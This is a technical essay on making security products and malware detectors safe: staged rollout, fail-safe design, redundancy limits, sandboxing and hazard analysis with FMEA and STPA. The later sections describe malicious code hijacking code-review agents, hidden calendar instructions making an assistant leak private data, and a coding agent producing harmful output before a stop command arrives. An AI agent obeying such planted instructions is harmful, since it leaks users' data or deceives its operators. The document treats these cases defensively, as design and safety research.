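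Any one of the first five fixes would probably have prevented the crash. The sixth would only have limited it to a small group of machines. A sensor that loaded the file was bound to crash at the next such event, so *p* was close to 1 for machines with an affected version. Even if each canary machine had only a 50% chance of running an affected version, a group of ten would have revealed the fault 99.9% of the time.

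The most instructive mistake was in the validator, which took the number of inputs from the same incorrect definition and so could not detect the error. Earlier successes were not evidence of safety either, because no previous item had used the 21st field.

### What the failure implies for learned components

CrowdStrike states that the faulty content was "separate and distinct" from the AI on its sensors. The content consisted of human-written rules, while the models ship with the sensor. The outage therefore doesn't show that learned components are dangerous or how often they fail.

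It does show that a data file can crash a program just as new code can, and a model is a data file. A model that expects 2,568 features from code that supplies 2,567 has the same defect. A feature that is zero in every test file resembles the wildcard, because the tests never exercise the part of the model that uses that feature. Vendors should therefore check the number and order of features at build time and again at run time, and stage every model update, even one that changes no code.

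Certification has the same gap. Each sensor release had passed Microsoft's driver tests with the content current at the time, but later content changed what the certified driver did. A new model delivered separately would also change the driver's behavior.

The comparison with the CrowdStrike outage doesn't hold for the most common failure of a learned component, a wrong verdict. CrowdStrike could correct a number and state that the scenario can't recur, but retraining a model can't guarantee that a wrong verdict won't recur. The crash was also obvious within minutes, whereas a model that has started to miss one malware family causes no crash and may go unnoticed for weeks. The outage was close to an ideal case for staged rollout, which can do less to protect a detector's accuracy.

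### Microsoft's requirements and the crashes of August 2026

Microsoft has since made staged rollout a condition of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus vendors. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says members must release updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response procedures. CrowdStrike says in the same announcement that it meets all the new standards. Weston told CRN that dozens of vendors complied and some needed more time. Weston also called safe deployment the most important measure, whether or not a product runs in the kernel.

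The announcement sets no minimum ring size or waiting time, so a vendor could comply with rings too small to reveal many faults. Microsoft has long required members to pass an independent laboratory's test every year. Those laboratories mainly assess how well a product protects against malware, so a good result is weak evidence of how safely the vendor releases updates.

On August 18, 2026, Microsoft Defender's quick and full scans started crashing after a detection update, and offline scans froze at around 90%. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* lists five faulty versions, from 1.457.222.0 to 1.457.230.0. Microsoft fixed the problem in version 1.457.236.0. SC Media reports that some users had already reinstalled Windows, and others suspected an infection. CyberInsider found no evidence to support some users' claim that the failure was caused by a change to address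 ShieldBreak, a recently disclosed flaw in Defender.

The damage was much smaller than in 2024. The scanning process crashed but Windows kept running, and CyberInsider reports that real-time protection may have stayed active. This fits Microsoft's policy of keeping daily updates out of the kernel. But the crashes reached customers despite a staged release. Microsoft had given no official explanation when CyberInsider reported on them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a learned component was involved or which safeguard failed. The company's monitoring may have given little weight to failed scans.

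The quick succession of versions made things worse. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender va in crash durante le scansioni* (2026) explains that a computer could receive one faulty version, then a newer one with the same fault. Going back to an older version reportedly restored the scans. A stop rule should therefore also hold back later updates until someone has found the cause, or the next routine update will undo the rollback.

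### The price of waiting

While an update is held in one rollout ring, the remaining customers go without it, and vendors are under pressure to release faster. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one month of 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. It also attributes most of a series of large outages that November to upgrades that went wrong. These were mostly ordinary software updates, but vendors face the same choice between releasing quickly and rolling out in stages when they update detectors.

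The harm from delaying an update is best measured by how many customers encounter malware that only the update would stop. The number of new malware samples is a poor substitute. Ghiani and colleagues cite a figure of about 450,000 a day, so more than 100,000 new files appear during a six-hour wait, but the old model already catches most of them, and most customers will never encounter the rest.

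Waiting pays if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the harm from delay. With *q* as the probability that an update is faulty, *H* as the harm if a faulty update reaches everyone, *t* as the wait in days and *E* as the cost of a day without the update, and assuming that the wait catches every fault early, the condition is:

*qH* > *tE*

Suppose a million machines each run five new programs a day, and 1 in 10,000 of those programs is malicious, for a total of 500 a day. If a new model catches 96% of them instead of 95%, each day of delay lets through five more. At an assumed cost of $10,000 each, *E*, the daily cost of delay, is $50,000. Suppose also that 1 update in 200 would disable a tenth of the machines, at a cost of $500 per machine. The cost of such a failure, *H*, is $50 million, and the expected cost, *qH*, is $250,000. This is five times *E*, which justifies a wait of up to five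 days.

The justified wait is shorter in an outbreak. If 1 machine in 10,000 meets a new kind of malware each day and only the update stops it, *E* is $1 million and the longest justified wait is six hours. The vendor can still release the update to a ring of 1% of machines first. Waiting an hour before releasing it to the rest costs about $41,000 in extra infections, and the ring's 10,000 machines are more than enough to reveal a fault that disables one in ten. An urgent update therefore justifies a shorter wait, but hardly ever justifies releasing to everyone at once.

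These amounts are invented, and a vendor would have to estimate its own. Based on them, it might take days to roll out a model that is slightly better on average, but only about an hour to roll out a signature against malware that is spreading now. The vendor will miss rare regressions in such a short rollout, which is more acceptable for a narrow signature than for a model that classifies every file.

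Customers can also delay updates themselves. Microsoft lets administrators apply detection updates less often on critical servers, so that any fault appears first on other companies' machines. This works only if other companies don't also wait, and it does little for a company whose servers run software nobody else has.

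## Limiting the harm of a wrong verdict or a compromised component

Some faults get past every test and rollout ring, and even a detector that works as intended gives wrong verdicts every day. The harm depends on which actions the product can take by itself and what a faulty component can reach.

### When there is no verdict

A detector sometimes returns no verdict, because it crashes on a file, runs out of time or loses contact with the vendor's servers. A product that then lets the file through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

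Some systems have a state that is nearly always safe. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway control system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. Stopping trains causes delays but rarely hurts anyone. Security products, however, usually protect systems in which stopping can do as much harm as continuing.

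Scanner failures are easiest to handle in a mail filter, because mail can wait. If the filter fails open, delivering messages unscanned, anyone who can crash the scanner can deliver malware. If it fails closed by rejecting messages, a scanner outage stops customers' email from reaching the company. Holding the message and scanning it again later avoids both problems, except when an attachment crashes the scanner every time. The filter can deliver such a message without its attachment.

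If a security product on a hospital workstation can't check programs during a network outage, blocking them all would stop medication software that a nurse may need within minutes, and allowing them all would let ransomware run. The product can instead allow programs whose cryptographic fingerprints match those of programs that ran on the workstation yesterday, and hold new ones. This would still block a medication software update that arrives during the outage, so the hospital needs someone who can authorise it.

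A login check scores each sign-in for signs that someone has stolen the password. If the check fails closed, nobody can sign in, including the administrators who would repair it. If it fails open, a thief who can overload it can use a stolen password at any time. A better fallback is to require a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, from everyone until the check works again.

The cost threshold C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) also applies here, but without a verdict the product has to estimate the probability that a file is malicious from the failure itself. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of malicious files on which the scanner fails, and *f* the share of harmless files on which it fails. Then:

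P(malicious | failure) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 1 file in 10,000 is malicious and the scanner fails by accident on 1 file in 10,000, whether harmless or malicious. The probability that a file is malicious is then still 0.01% after the scanner fails on it. If attackers learn to crash the scanner and half of all malware does so, that probability rises to 33%. If holding a harmless file costs $10 and passing a malicious one costs $10,000, blocking is cheaper when the probability is above 0.1%. Failing open, which means passing files the scanner failed to check, is therefore cheaper when failures are accidental but much more expensive once attackers can cause them. A vendor can't know in advance what share of malware will crash the scanner, but it can count failures and switch to blocking when one kind suddenly becomes common.

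### The DigiCert certificates

A wrong verdict does less harm if someone can reverse the action that follows. In spring 2026, Microsoft Defender wrongly quarantined two root certificates of DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates. Windows accepts a website's or program's certificate if a chain of signatures connects it to a root certificate in the computer's trust store, so removing a root can invalidate every certificate that depends on it.

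An April 30 update to Microsoft Defender introduced a false detection. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* reports that Defender classified the entries for DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4 as high-severity malware and automatically quarantined them, which is its standard procedure.

iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not yet explained the detection, and that researchers suspected a link to a recent theft at DigiCert. The thief had obtained codes for 60 code-signing certificates, some of which later appeared on malware. Microsoft has since confirmed the link. Underhill's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (2026) reports that Microsoft had added detections for the compromised certificates, and that the logic was so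 broad that it also matched the legitimate root certificates.

The explanation leaves out why release checks missed the error. DigiCert had revoked the last of the 60 certificates on April 17, as a researcher quoted by iTnews pointed out, so there was probably time to test the new detection against a list of root certificates. The published accounts attribute the error to detection logic and don't mention a model, so the case is evidence about containment but provides little evidence of how often learned components make mistakes.

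Quarantine limited the damage from Defender's false alert. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) wrote for DigiCert that the corrected update should restore the certificates automatically. But Notebookcheck reports that administrators who restrict updates had to check the restoration by hand, and that some users still saw the alert on a later version. According to Underhill, some organisations had treated the alert as a real infection and rebuilt entire systems, which no update could reverse.

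For an action to be reversible, the product has to keep the original object with its location and permissions, and developers have to test restoring the object as well as removing it. Restoration also must not depend on anything the action removed. For example, a product that quarantined the certificate it uses to verify its own updates could not install the update that corrects the mistake.

Even a justified block can make it harder for customers to recover their data. In April 2026, Microsoft updated a Windows blocklist to include versions of a driver with a serious known flaw. Several backup products relied on the driver, and iTnews reports that they could no longer mount backup images and that users could have trouble restoring from them. A vendor should therefore find out what depends on a component before blocking it.

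### Protected files and limits on reach

A list of objects that the product may never remove would have prevented the DigiCert incident. Earlier sections used such a list for testing. At run time, the code that carries out actions should hold the list, separate from the detector, so that a bad detection update can't change it.

The list needs an exception because a listed object can lose its trusted status. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) published its response to the compromise of keys belonging to eMudhra, another certificate authority. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that the case spread to eight more authorities and that Microsoft withdrew its trust. A product that refused every removal of a root certificate would have left customers exposed. Instead, the product could require a separate command, signed by two people at the vendor, to remove a listed object. An ordinary detection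 update could not contain this command.

A vendor can't list every important file, so it also makes sense to limit how many machines one verdict can affect. This limit covers cases that staged rollout misses, such as when a popular program is updated months after a model has reached every customer and the model can then flag the new version everywhere.

Counting removals after they happen may be too slow to limit the harm of a wrong verdict. If a million machines encounter the file within an hour, about 16,700 remove it each minute, so a server that totals reports once a minute would detect far too late that removals had passed a limit of 500. A stricter design requires each machine to get a permit from the server before removing the file, with at most 500 permits per verdict. The remaining machines only raise an alert until an analyst has examined the file. Each verdict needs its own allowance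 because an attacker could use up a shared one with worthless files.

The limit also delays the response to real outbreaks. Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to review a verdict and the malware reaches 100 new machines an hour, or 25 during the wait. If each infection costs $10,000, the delay costs $250,000. Wrongly removing a program from the other 999,500 machines, at $2,500 per machine, would cost about $2.5 billion. Waiting is then cheaper if more than about 1 in 10,000 of the verdicts that reach the limit are wrong. These amounts are invented, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they changed considerably.

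### Asking a person first

Human approval works only for a small share of actions. The thousand office computers in the earlier example produce five or six alerts per working day, which one analyst can easily read. A million such computers would produce about 5,500, which would take over 900 hours a day to review at ten minutes each.

A vendor can reduce the number of approval requests by asking once per file instead of once per machine, and only for disruptive actions such as isolating a server. The person reviewing the request also needs evidence beyond the detector's score, such as the file's age and the number of machines that have it, because a score of 0.98 alone gives them little basis for refusing.

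The product also needs a rule for when no analyst responds. One option is to let an action expire. For example, the product could isolate a server for 30 minutes and then reconnect it unless an analyst has extended the isolation. This limits the disruption from a false positive at night, but an intruder who waits half an hour gets the connection back. A company should choose the default separately for each important server.

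### Why a second detector helps less than expected

A second detector can catch malware that the first one misses, but how much it helps depends on whether their misses are independent. If two detectors each miss 5% of malware and their misses are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% gets past both. Independence is a strong assumption, and it failed in a well-known experiment published in 1986.

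Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

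However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the expected number as 127 if the programs had failed independently. For example, a program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 of a million inputs. The first failed 2,297 times in total and the second 936, so about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently.

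The students had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. For instance, more than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for only one of the two angles that indicate it. About half the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that the result might not extend beyond their one, fairly small program.

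*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. The 48 accepted programs came from different models and used three programming languages, but they failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many calculated the wrong kind of circle for the same two conditions. Ron and colleagues trace much of the overlap to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame in their own experiment.

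Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Voting was therefore very effective against one bad program but much less effective against mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

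Shared difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 90% of malicious files are easy and no detector misses them, while each detector misses a random half of the other 10%. Every detector then misses 5% overall. Two detectors miss the same file with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, even though neither one's result on a given file affects the other's. In general, if *m* is the average miss rate and detectors of equal quality find the same files difficult:

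joint miss rate = *m*² + variance of the miss probability across files

| Relation between detectors that each miss 5% | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 10% of files are hard for all of them | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Identical misses | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, a second detector halves the misses instead of cutting them by 95%. It can also nearly double the false positives if the product blocks whatever either detector flags. Requiring both to agree reduces false positives but increases misses, so it is more suitable for deletion than for alerts.

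Detectors trained on shared data have even more in common than the students' programs. If the antivirus labels for a new malware family are wrong, every model trained on them learns the same error. If the models also use the same parser, one fault in it can corrupt the features they all receive. Attackers can exploit the similarity too, as the transfer attacks on Gmail's file router showed.

Developers who combine two detectors should run both on the same test files and count the files that both miss, instead of multiplying their published miss rates. A useful second layer relies on different evidence from the first. For example, a rule that stops any unknown program from rewriting hundreds of documents doesn't depend on what the program's file looked like before it ran. An offline backup can still restore the documents when every detector has failed.

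### Parsers, model files and privileges

The measures so far address only wrong verdicts, but an attacker may also take over the code around the model. The most exposed part is the parser, which reads files that attackers wrote. A memory error in it can let a crafted file run commands with the parser's privileges before the model computes a score.

Loading a model can also be dangerous because some model formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Anyone who can replace such a file can control the program. A safer format contains only numbers and their dimensions. The product should also check the vendor's digital signature and the size of every array before using the model.

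A sandbox limits what a compromised program can do by restricting its access to files, the network and other programs. A product can divide the work like this:

1. A sandboxed process opens the suspicious file and extracts the features. It has no network access and can't write to the disk.
2. A separate process checks that the features have the expected number and ranges, and runs the model.
3. A small service with high privileges carries out the action. It accepts only a few commands, such as "quarantine this file", and enforces the protected list and the limit on machines.

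An attacker who takes over the sandboxed process doesn't get control of the computer, but can still make malware look harmless by sending false features. The attacker can do the same for later files if the process keeps running, so the product should restart it often.

Moving security products out of the Windows kernel applies the same principle to crashes. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* describes the work as a response to the CrowdStrike failure, which stopped more than 8 million Windows devices. Microsoft planned to give selected vendors a first private preview of the new platform in July 2025.

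Microsoft also added quick machine recovery for computers that repeatedly fail to start. The computer enters a small recovery system, through which Microsoft can send a repair without anyone visiting the machine. The feature is on by default in Windows 11 Home, while administrators control it in business editions. iTnews reported that the recovery system became unusable after a Windows update in October 2025, so each update needs to be tested for recovery as well as normal operation.

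A component moved out of the kernel can still do harm through a wrong verdict. Microsoft already confines Defender's daily detection updates to user mode, and Defender could still remove the DigiCert certificates because it is designed to remove threats. Vendors have to restrict a component's authority to change the system separately from its ability to crash the system.

### What a proof about the surrounding code covers

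Sandboxes and other protective layers also contain mistakes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic found new flaws in macOS and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run in the kernel. Another flaw could let a security chip run unverified firmware.

Formal verification can rule out some of these mistakes. Developers state a property mathematically, and a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the code has it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, written by Anthropic's language model Claude in a project with Theorem, a verification company. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google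 project that tests open-source software with large numbers of generated inputs.

Claude turned the existing tests into specifications so that proofs could cover every input a specification allows, rather than only the inputs a test tries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude proved 239 entry points (places where a program calls the library) do not cause crashes under stated conditions. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. In the process, Claude found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes. Another was in libexpat, a widely used parser for the XML data format.

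These results matter for detectors because parsers and decompression libraries are the first code to process an attacker's file. But the proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux. A Windows laptop with an Intel processor runs different machine code, so a vendor would need new proofs for a product that runs on one. A proof that a parser never crashes also doesn't show that it extracts the right features or that the model's verdict is correct.

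Someone also has to state a property before it can be verified. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that verified software can still behave unexpectedly, because its designers cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Useful properties of a product's privileged service are fairly easy to state. One example is "no ordinary command removes a file on the protected list".

Writing such rules down helps even without a formal proof. Anthropic gave Claude the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke an unwritten rule. Help Net Security reports that Claude found 11 of them by reviewing only the code and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. With informal correctness proofs, supplying the rule raised the count from 8 to 21. Newer models remembered many of the older bugs from training, so the totals may be too high, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the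 improvement from stating the rule.

### Agents that read untrusted code

Companies also use agents based on language models to look for flaws in other people's code. In 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that malicious code can turn such agents against their users. The researchers argue that no change to the model can fix this, since current language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. They advise against letting any agent that reads untrusted data run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and against using agents at all in cyber defence and critical infrastructure.

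In a practical design, the code-review agent works in a temporary virtual machine with a read-only copy of the code and no passwords or access keys. The machine's only network connection is to the language model. The agent returns a report in a fixed format, and the company deletes the machine after each review. If the agent has to run the code it is reviewing, it should do so in another isolated machine with equally few permissions.

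The permissions must be enforced outside the agent, because a written instruction to avoid certain files is only more input to the model, which may not follow it. Approval prompts are a weak substitute. The AI Now Institute warns of "prompt fatigue", in which busy developers approve requests without examining them. Keeping passwords off the agent's machine protects them without relying on these approvals.

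The advice to avoid agents in cyber defence altogether is harder to accept, because the harm depends on how the company uses the agent's report. Isolation can't stop malicious code from misleading the agent into reporting that the code is safe. If a clean report lets the code skip other checks, the agent serves as a detector that attackers can influence directly through the code they write. If the company uses the agent only to find additional problems, a misled agent finds nothing, but the other checks still apply.

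## Hazard analysis: finding dangerous behaviour before release

Protected lists, limits on removals and sandboxes each guard against a danger somebody has already thought of. Vendors often learn of these dangers from accidents. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for them before release, when the design is still easy to change.

Error rates are a poor guide to dangerous behaviour, because a wrongly quarantined game and a wrongly quarantined root certificate each count as one false positive. A product can also do harm when its verdict is right. For example, Microsoft's justified block on a flawed driver interfered with backup products. Developers therefore have to ask which of the product's actions could cause harm, and in what circumstances, as well as how often the detector is wrong.

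### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from hardware engineering. A team records how each part of a system could fail, why, and what would follow. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. It addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

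One entry for a detector might look like this, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Detector; judges whether a program is malicious |
| Failure mode | Flags the harmless new version of a company's accounting program |
| Cause | The training data contain malware built from copies of older versions |
| Effect | The product quarantines the program on every machine, and the accounts department stops work |
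| Current control | Regression test on protected software, which covers only older versions |
| Severity | 4 |
| Likelihood | 2 |
| Difficulty of detection | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 |
| Action | Require an analyst's approval after the first ten removals |

Multiplying the scores is the method's best-known weakness. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a scale on which a likelihood of 1 stands for 0.01% and a likelihood of 5 for 50%. Going from 1 to 5 makes a failure 5,000 times as likely but raises its priority number only fivefold. The paper's severity scale runs from 1 (no impact) to 5 (catastrophic), so a failure with no impact and a 50% chance gets the same number as an equally detectable catastrophe with a 0.01% chance.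 A team should review every failure of the highest severity, whatever its number, and estimate probabilities and costs directly where it can.

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), adapts FMEA to machine learning. It divides model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and provides a template that lists typical failures and remedies for each step. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on outdated information. The parser fault described earlier, which turned every import count into zero, would belong under data ingestion or validation. The examples come from self-driving vehicles, so a security vendor would have to add failures from its own field, such as antivirus labels that arrive late.

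FMEA works well for faults that start in one part. Sulaman and colleagues point out that it traces each effect to a single cause, so it is less suited to accidents that happen only when several circumstances coincide.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, covers accidents caused by "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes this description from the STPA handbook. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem. People and programs give commands based on their information about the system, which can be wrong or out of date.

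Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and a security vendor's cloud service can order all of them to quarantine a file. In step 1, the analysts list the losses that the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them:

- Loss 1: the company can't carry out essential work.
- Loss 2: an attacker steals or destroys the company's data.
- Hazard 1: machines lack a program that staff need (can lead to loss 1).
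- Hazard 2: malware can run on the company's machines (can lead to both losses).

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out, such as "machines must always have the programs that staff need". The two constraints are in tension, because a product could satisfy the one from hazard 1 by never quarantining anything and the one from hazard 2 by quarantining everything.

Step 2 is a model of who controls what. It shows the commands that each controller can give and the feedback that it receives.

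| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's service | Orders machines to quarantine or restore a file | Verdicts, how many machines have run the file, confirmations |
| Company's administrator | Approves, cancels or reverses orders | Notices from the service, complaints from staff |
| Endpoint program on each machine | Moves the file into or out of quarantine | Whether the move succeeded |

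The feedback column deserves as much attention as the commands. Google reports that most of its developers design the command path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. Its analysts often find feedback missing when they introduce STPA to a new team.

### Four ways an order can be unsafe

In step 3, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. The handbook gives four ways, shown here for the command "quarantine this file on every machine".

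| Problem | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The service gives no order while ransomware spreads | 2 |
| Wrongly given | The service orders the removal of a harmless program that staff need | 1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The order arrives after the ransomware has started encrypting documents | 2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The service closes the order after 700 machines have confirmed it, while 300 infected laptops are switched off | 2 |

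Evaluating the detector covers part of the first two rows. Even a perfect detector would not prevent the problems in the other two, which concern the timing and duration of orders.

Delay matters in other systems as well. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imagined AI company. One unsafe action they found was a justified stop command that came only after the agent had produced harmful output. A slow approval procedure or a warning waiting in a queue could cause this delay even if no part was broken.

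### When every part works as specified

Step 4 explains how each unsafe action could come about. Google engineers, writing for the computing association USENIX, look for four kinds of cause: the controller may decide wrongly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may not arrive, or the thing it controls may not respond correctly.

They illustrate this with an outage at Google in 2021. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a smaller quota as designed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it sent no notification that a change was pending. When the smaller quota took effect, it caused a significant outage.

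The usage figure was wrong in that case, but a quarantine product can fail in a similar way even when every figure is right. Suppose its specification lets the service remove a suspicious file without approval if nobody has run it for 14 days, because removing an unused file should not disturb anyone. The product also deletes quarantined files after 14 days to save space.

1. On June 30, the company runs its monthly payroll program.
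2. On July 14, the detector flags the program. Its specification allows 1 false positive per 100,000 harmless programs, and this is one of them.
3. The service correctly finds that nobody has run the program for 14 days. It orders the removal, and every machine complies.
4. On July 28, the product deletes the quarantined copies on schedule.
5. On July 31, the company can't pay its staff, and the product has no copy left to restore.

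Every part met its specification, so testing the parts individually would not reveal the problem. An FMEA entry for the detector would list the false positive, but probably not its combination with a monthly schedule and a 14-day deletion rule. The mistake is in the specification, which treats "unused for 14 days" as "not needed".

### From scenarios to requirements

The analysts then write a requirement that would prevent each scenario or limit its harm.

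| Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missing: a machine has lost contact with the service | Without contact, the machine must still quarantine files on its latest stored list of confirmed malware |
| Wrongly given: the service removes a program that a scheduled task needs | Before ordering a removal, the service must check whether scheduled tasks or other programs depend on the file |
| Out of order: a laptop receives "restore" before the older "quarantine" order | Orders for a file must carry rising numbers, and machines must ignore any order older than the last one they received |
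| Stopped too soon: switched-off laptops keep the malware | The service must keep the order open until every machine in the company's inventory has confirmed it |
| All parts work as specified: the payroll program disappears | The product must keep quarantined files for at least 400 days, and must notify an administrator before removing a file nobody is running |

A developer can test all of these requirements without knowing the detector's error rate. To test the numbered orders, a tester sends them to a machine in the wrong sequence and checks that the file stays where it is. The last requirement reduces safety only slightly, because the product can stop an unused file from starting while it waits for the administrator.

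New requirements can create new hazards. A machine that acts on a stored list while out of contact may repeat a false positive that the vendor has already withdrawn. The analysts therefore have to redo steps 3 and 4 for the changed design, and might make stored entries expire after a week unless the service renews them.

The analysis also needs repeating after release. Carlucci and colleagues describe how sensible adjustments can add up to a hazard, as when staff grant exceptions one at a time, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review procedure while the workload grows. Replacing a model can immediately leave gaps in the controls around it, because people tuned them to the old model. This is a reason to review a quarantine product's analysis with each new model, even if nothing else has changed.

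### Bringing in an attacker

An attacker can deliberately cause each of the four unsafe actions. In STPA, analysts can go through every command and piece of feedback in the control structure and ask who could forge, block, delay or repeat it.

For the quarantine product, this reveals dangers that have little to do with the detector. An intruder with a stolen administrator password could order every machine to quarantine the company's backup program. An infected machine could falsely report that it had carried out a quarantine, and the service would then close the order. The design could require two administrators to approve any company-wide quarantine ordered manually, and could require the service not to rely only on an infected machine's own report.

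FMEA can include attackers too. Sulaman and colleagues describe "threat modes", such as an attacker posing as a measuring device. The attacker's cost and required access are a better basis for the likelihood score of a threat mode than past frequency. STPA also has an adaptation called STPA for Security, which the Dayton Daily News article *AFIT hosts Cybersecurity and Safety Technical Interchange meeting* attributes to Colonel William Young.

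Sometimes one rule covers both accidents and attacks. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. When a user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the assistant emails a colleague to move the meeting and reveals the reason. This leak is accidental, but hidden instructions in a calendar entry could cause the same one. Doshi and colleagues derive a rule that no email may contain details private to people other than its recipient, and want a separate program to check each email before the assistant can send it.

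Doshi and colleagues argue that adding a model to look for suspicious emails would only make leaks less likely, and a persistent attacker may need only one success. They tested their rule on a formal model of the assistant's tools, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rule and none with it. The result depends on private data being labelled correctly, and they have not yet built the checking program for real assistants. A security assistant that reads incident reports and can send messages would need a similar rule.

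Attackers may also target the analysis itself if a language model writes it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to language-model analysis tools. It identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with known errors. A vendor that uses such a tool should control who can edit the design documents and have an engineer compare the control structure the tool produces with the actual product.

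### Evidence from practice

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises the best-known evidence for STPA in software, a pilot at Google. Two engineers analysed a Google system part-time for five months. They judged that doing the analysis at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. If they spent half their time on it, the pilot took five person-months, which is a small effort if it prevents even one major outage.

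However, such a retrospective judgement is weak evidence. After an incident, its cause is easy to recognise in a list of defects, but beforehand somebody has to pick it out from the rest and persuade colleagues to fix it. No second team analysed the same system with another method, so the engineers' usual reviews might have found the same defects with equal effort. A fair assessment would also count the incidents that the analysis missed and the warnings that no incident followed. John Thomas, who co-wrote Google's account of the pilot, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

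Google's later reports have the same problem. The USENIX article says that an analysis takes some engineer-weeks and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that the method has prevented major incidents. Nobody can observe a prevented incident, so Google would have to support this claim by comparing the systems it analysed with similar systems it did not analyse.

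Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for a research agent at an AI company. The analysis revealed causes that were not spelled out in the argument, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers object. But the argument was only a sketch, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small pilot, record its cost and compare the hazards identified with those they already know.

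### Controlled comparisons

Few researchers have compared the methods directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using STPA for one, FMEA for another and fault tree analysis for the third. In fault tree analysis, analysts work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

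| Method | Average share of requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is more effective but slower. By these averages, students using STPA also found about 10% more requirements per minute than those using FMEA, so the extra time doesn't explain the whole difference. But each average comes from only three group reports by beginners. The shares are also based on the requirements the students reported, not all that exist, so a longer list counts as better even if some entries matter little.

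Sulaman and colleagues analysed one car collision-avoidance system with both FMEA and STPA. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, and 13 of these were found with both methods. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. The same researchers did both analyses, starting with STPA, which may have helped them with FMEA.

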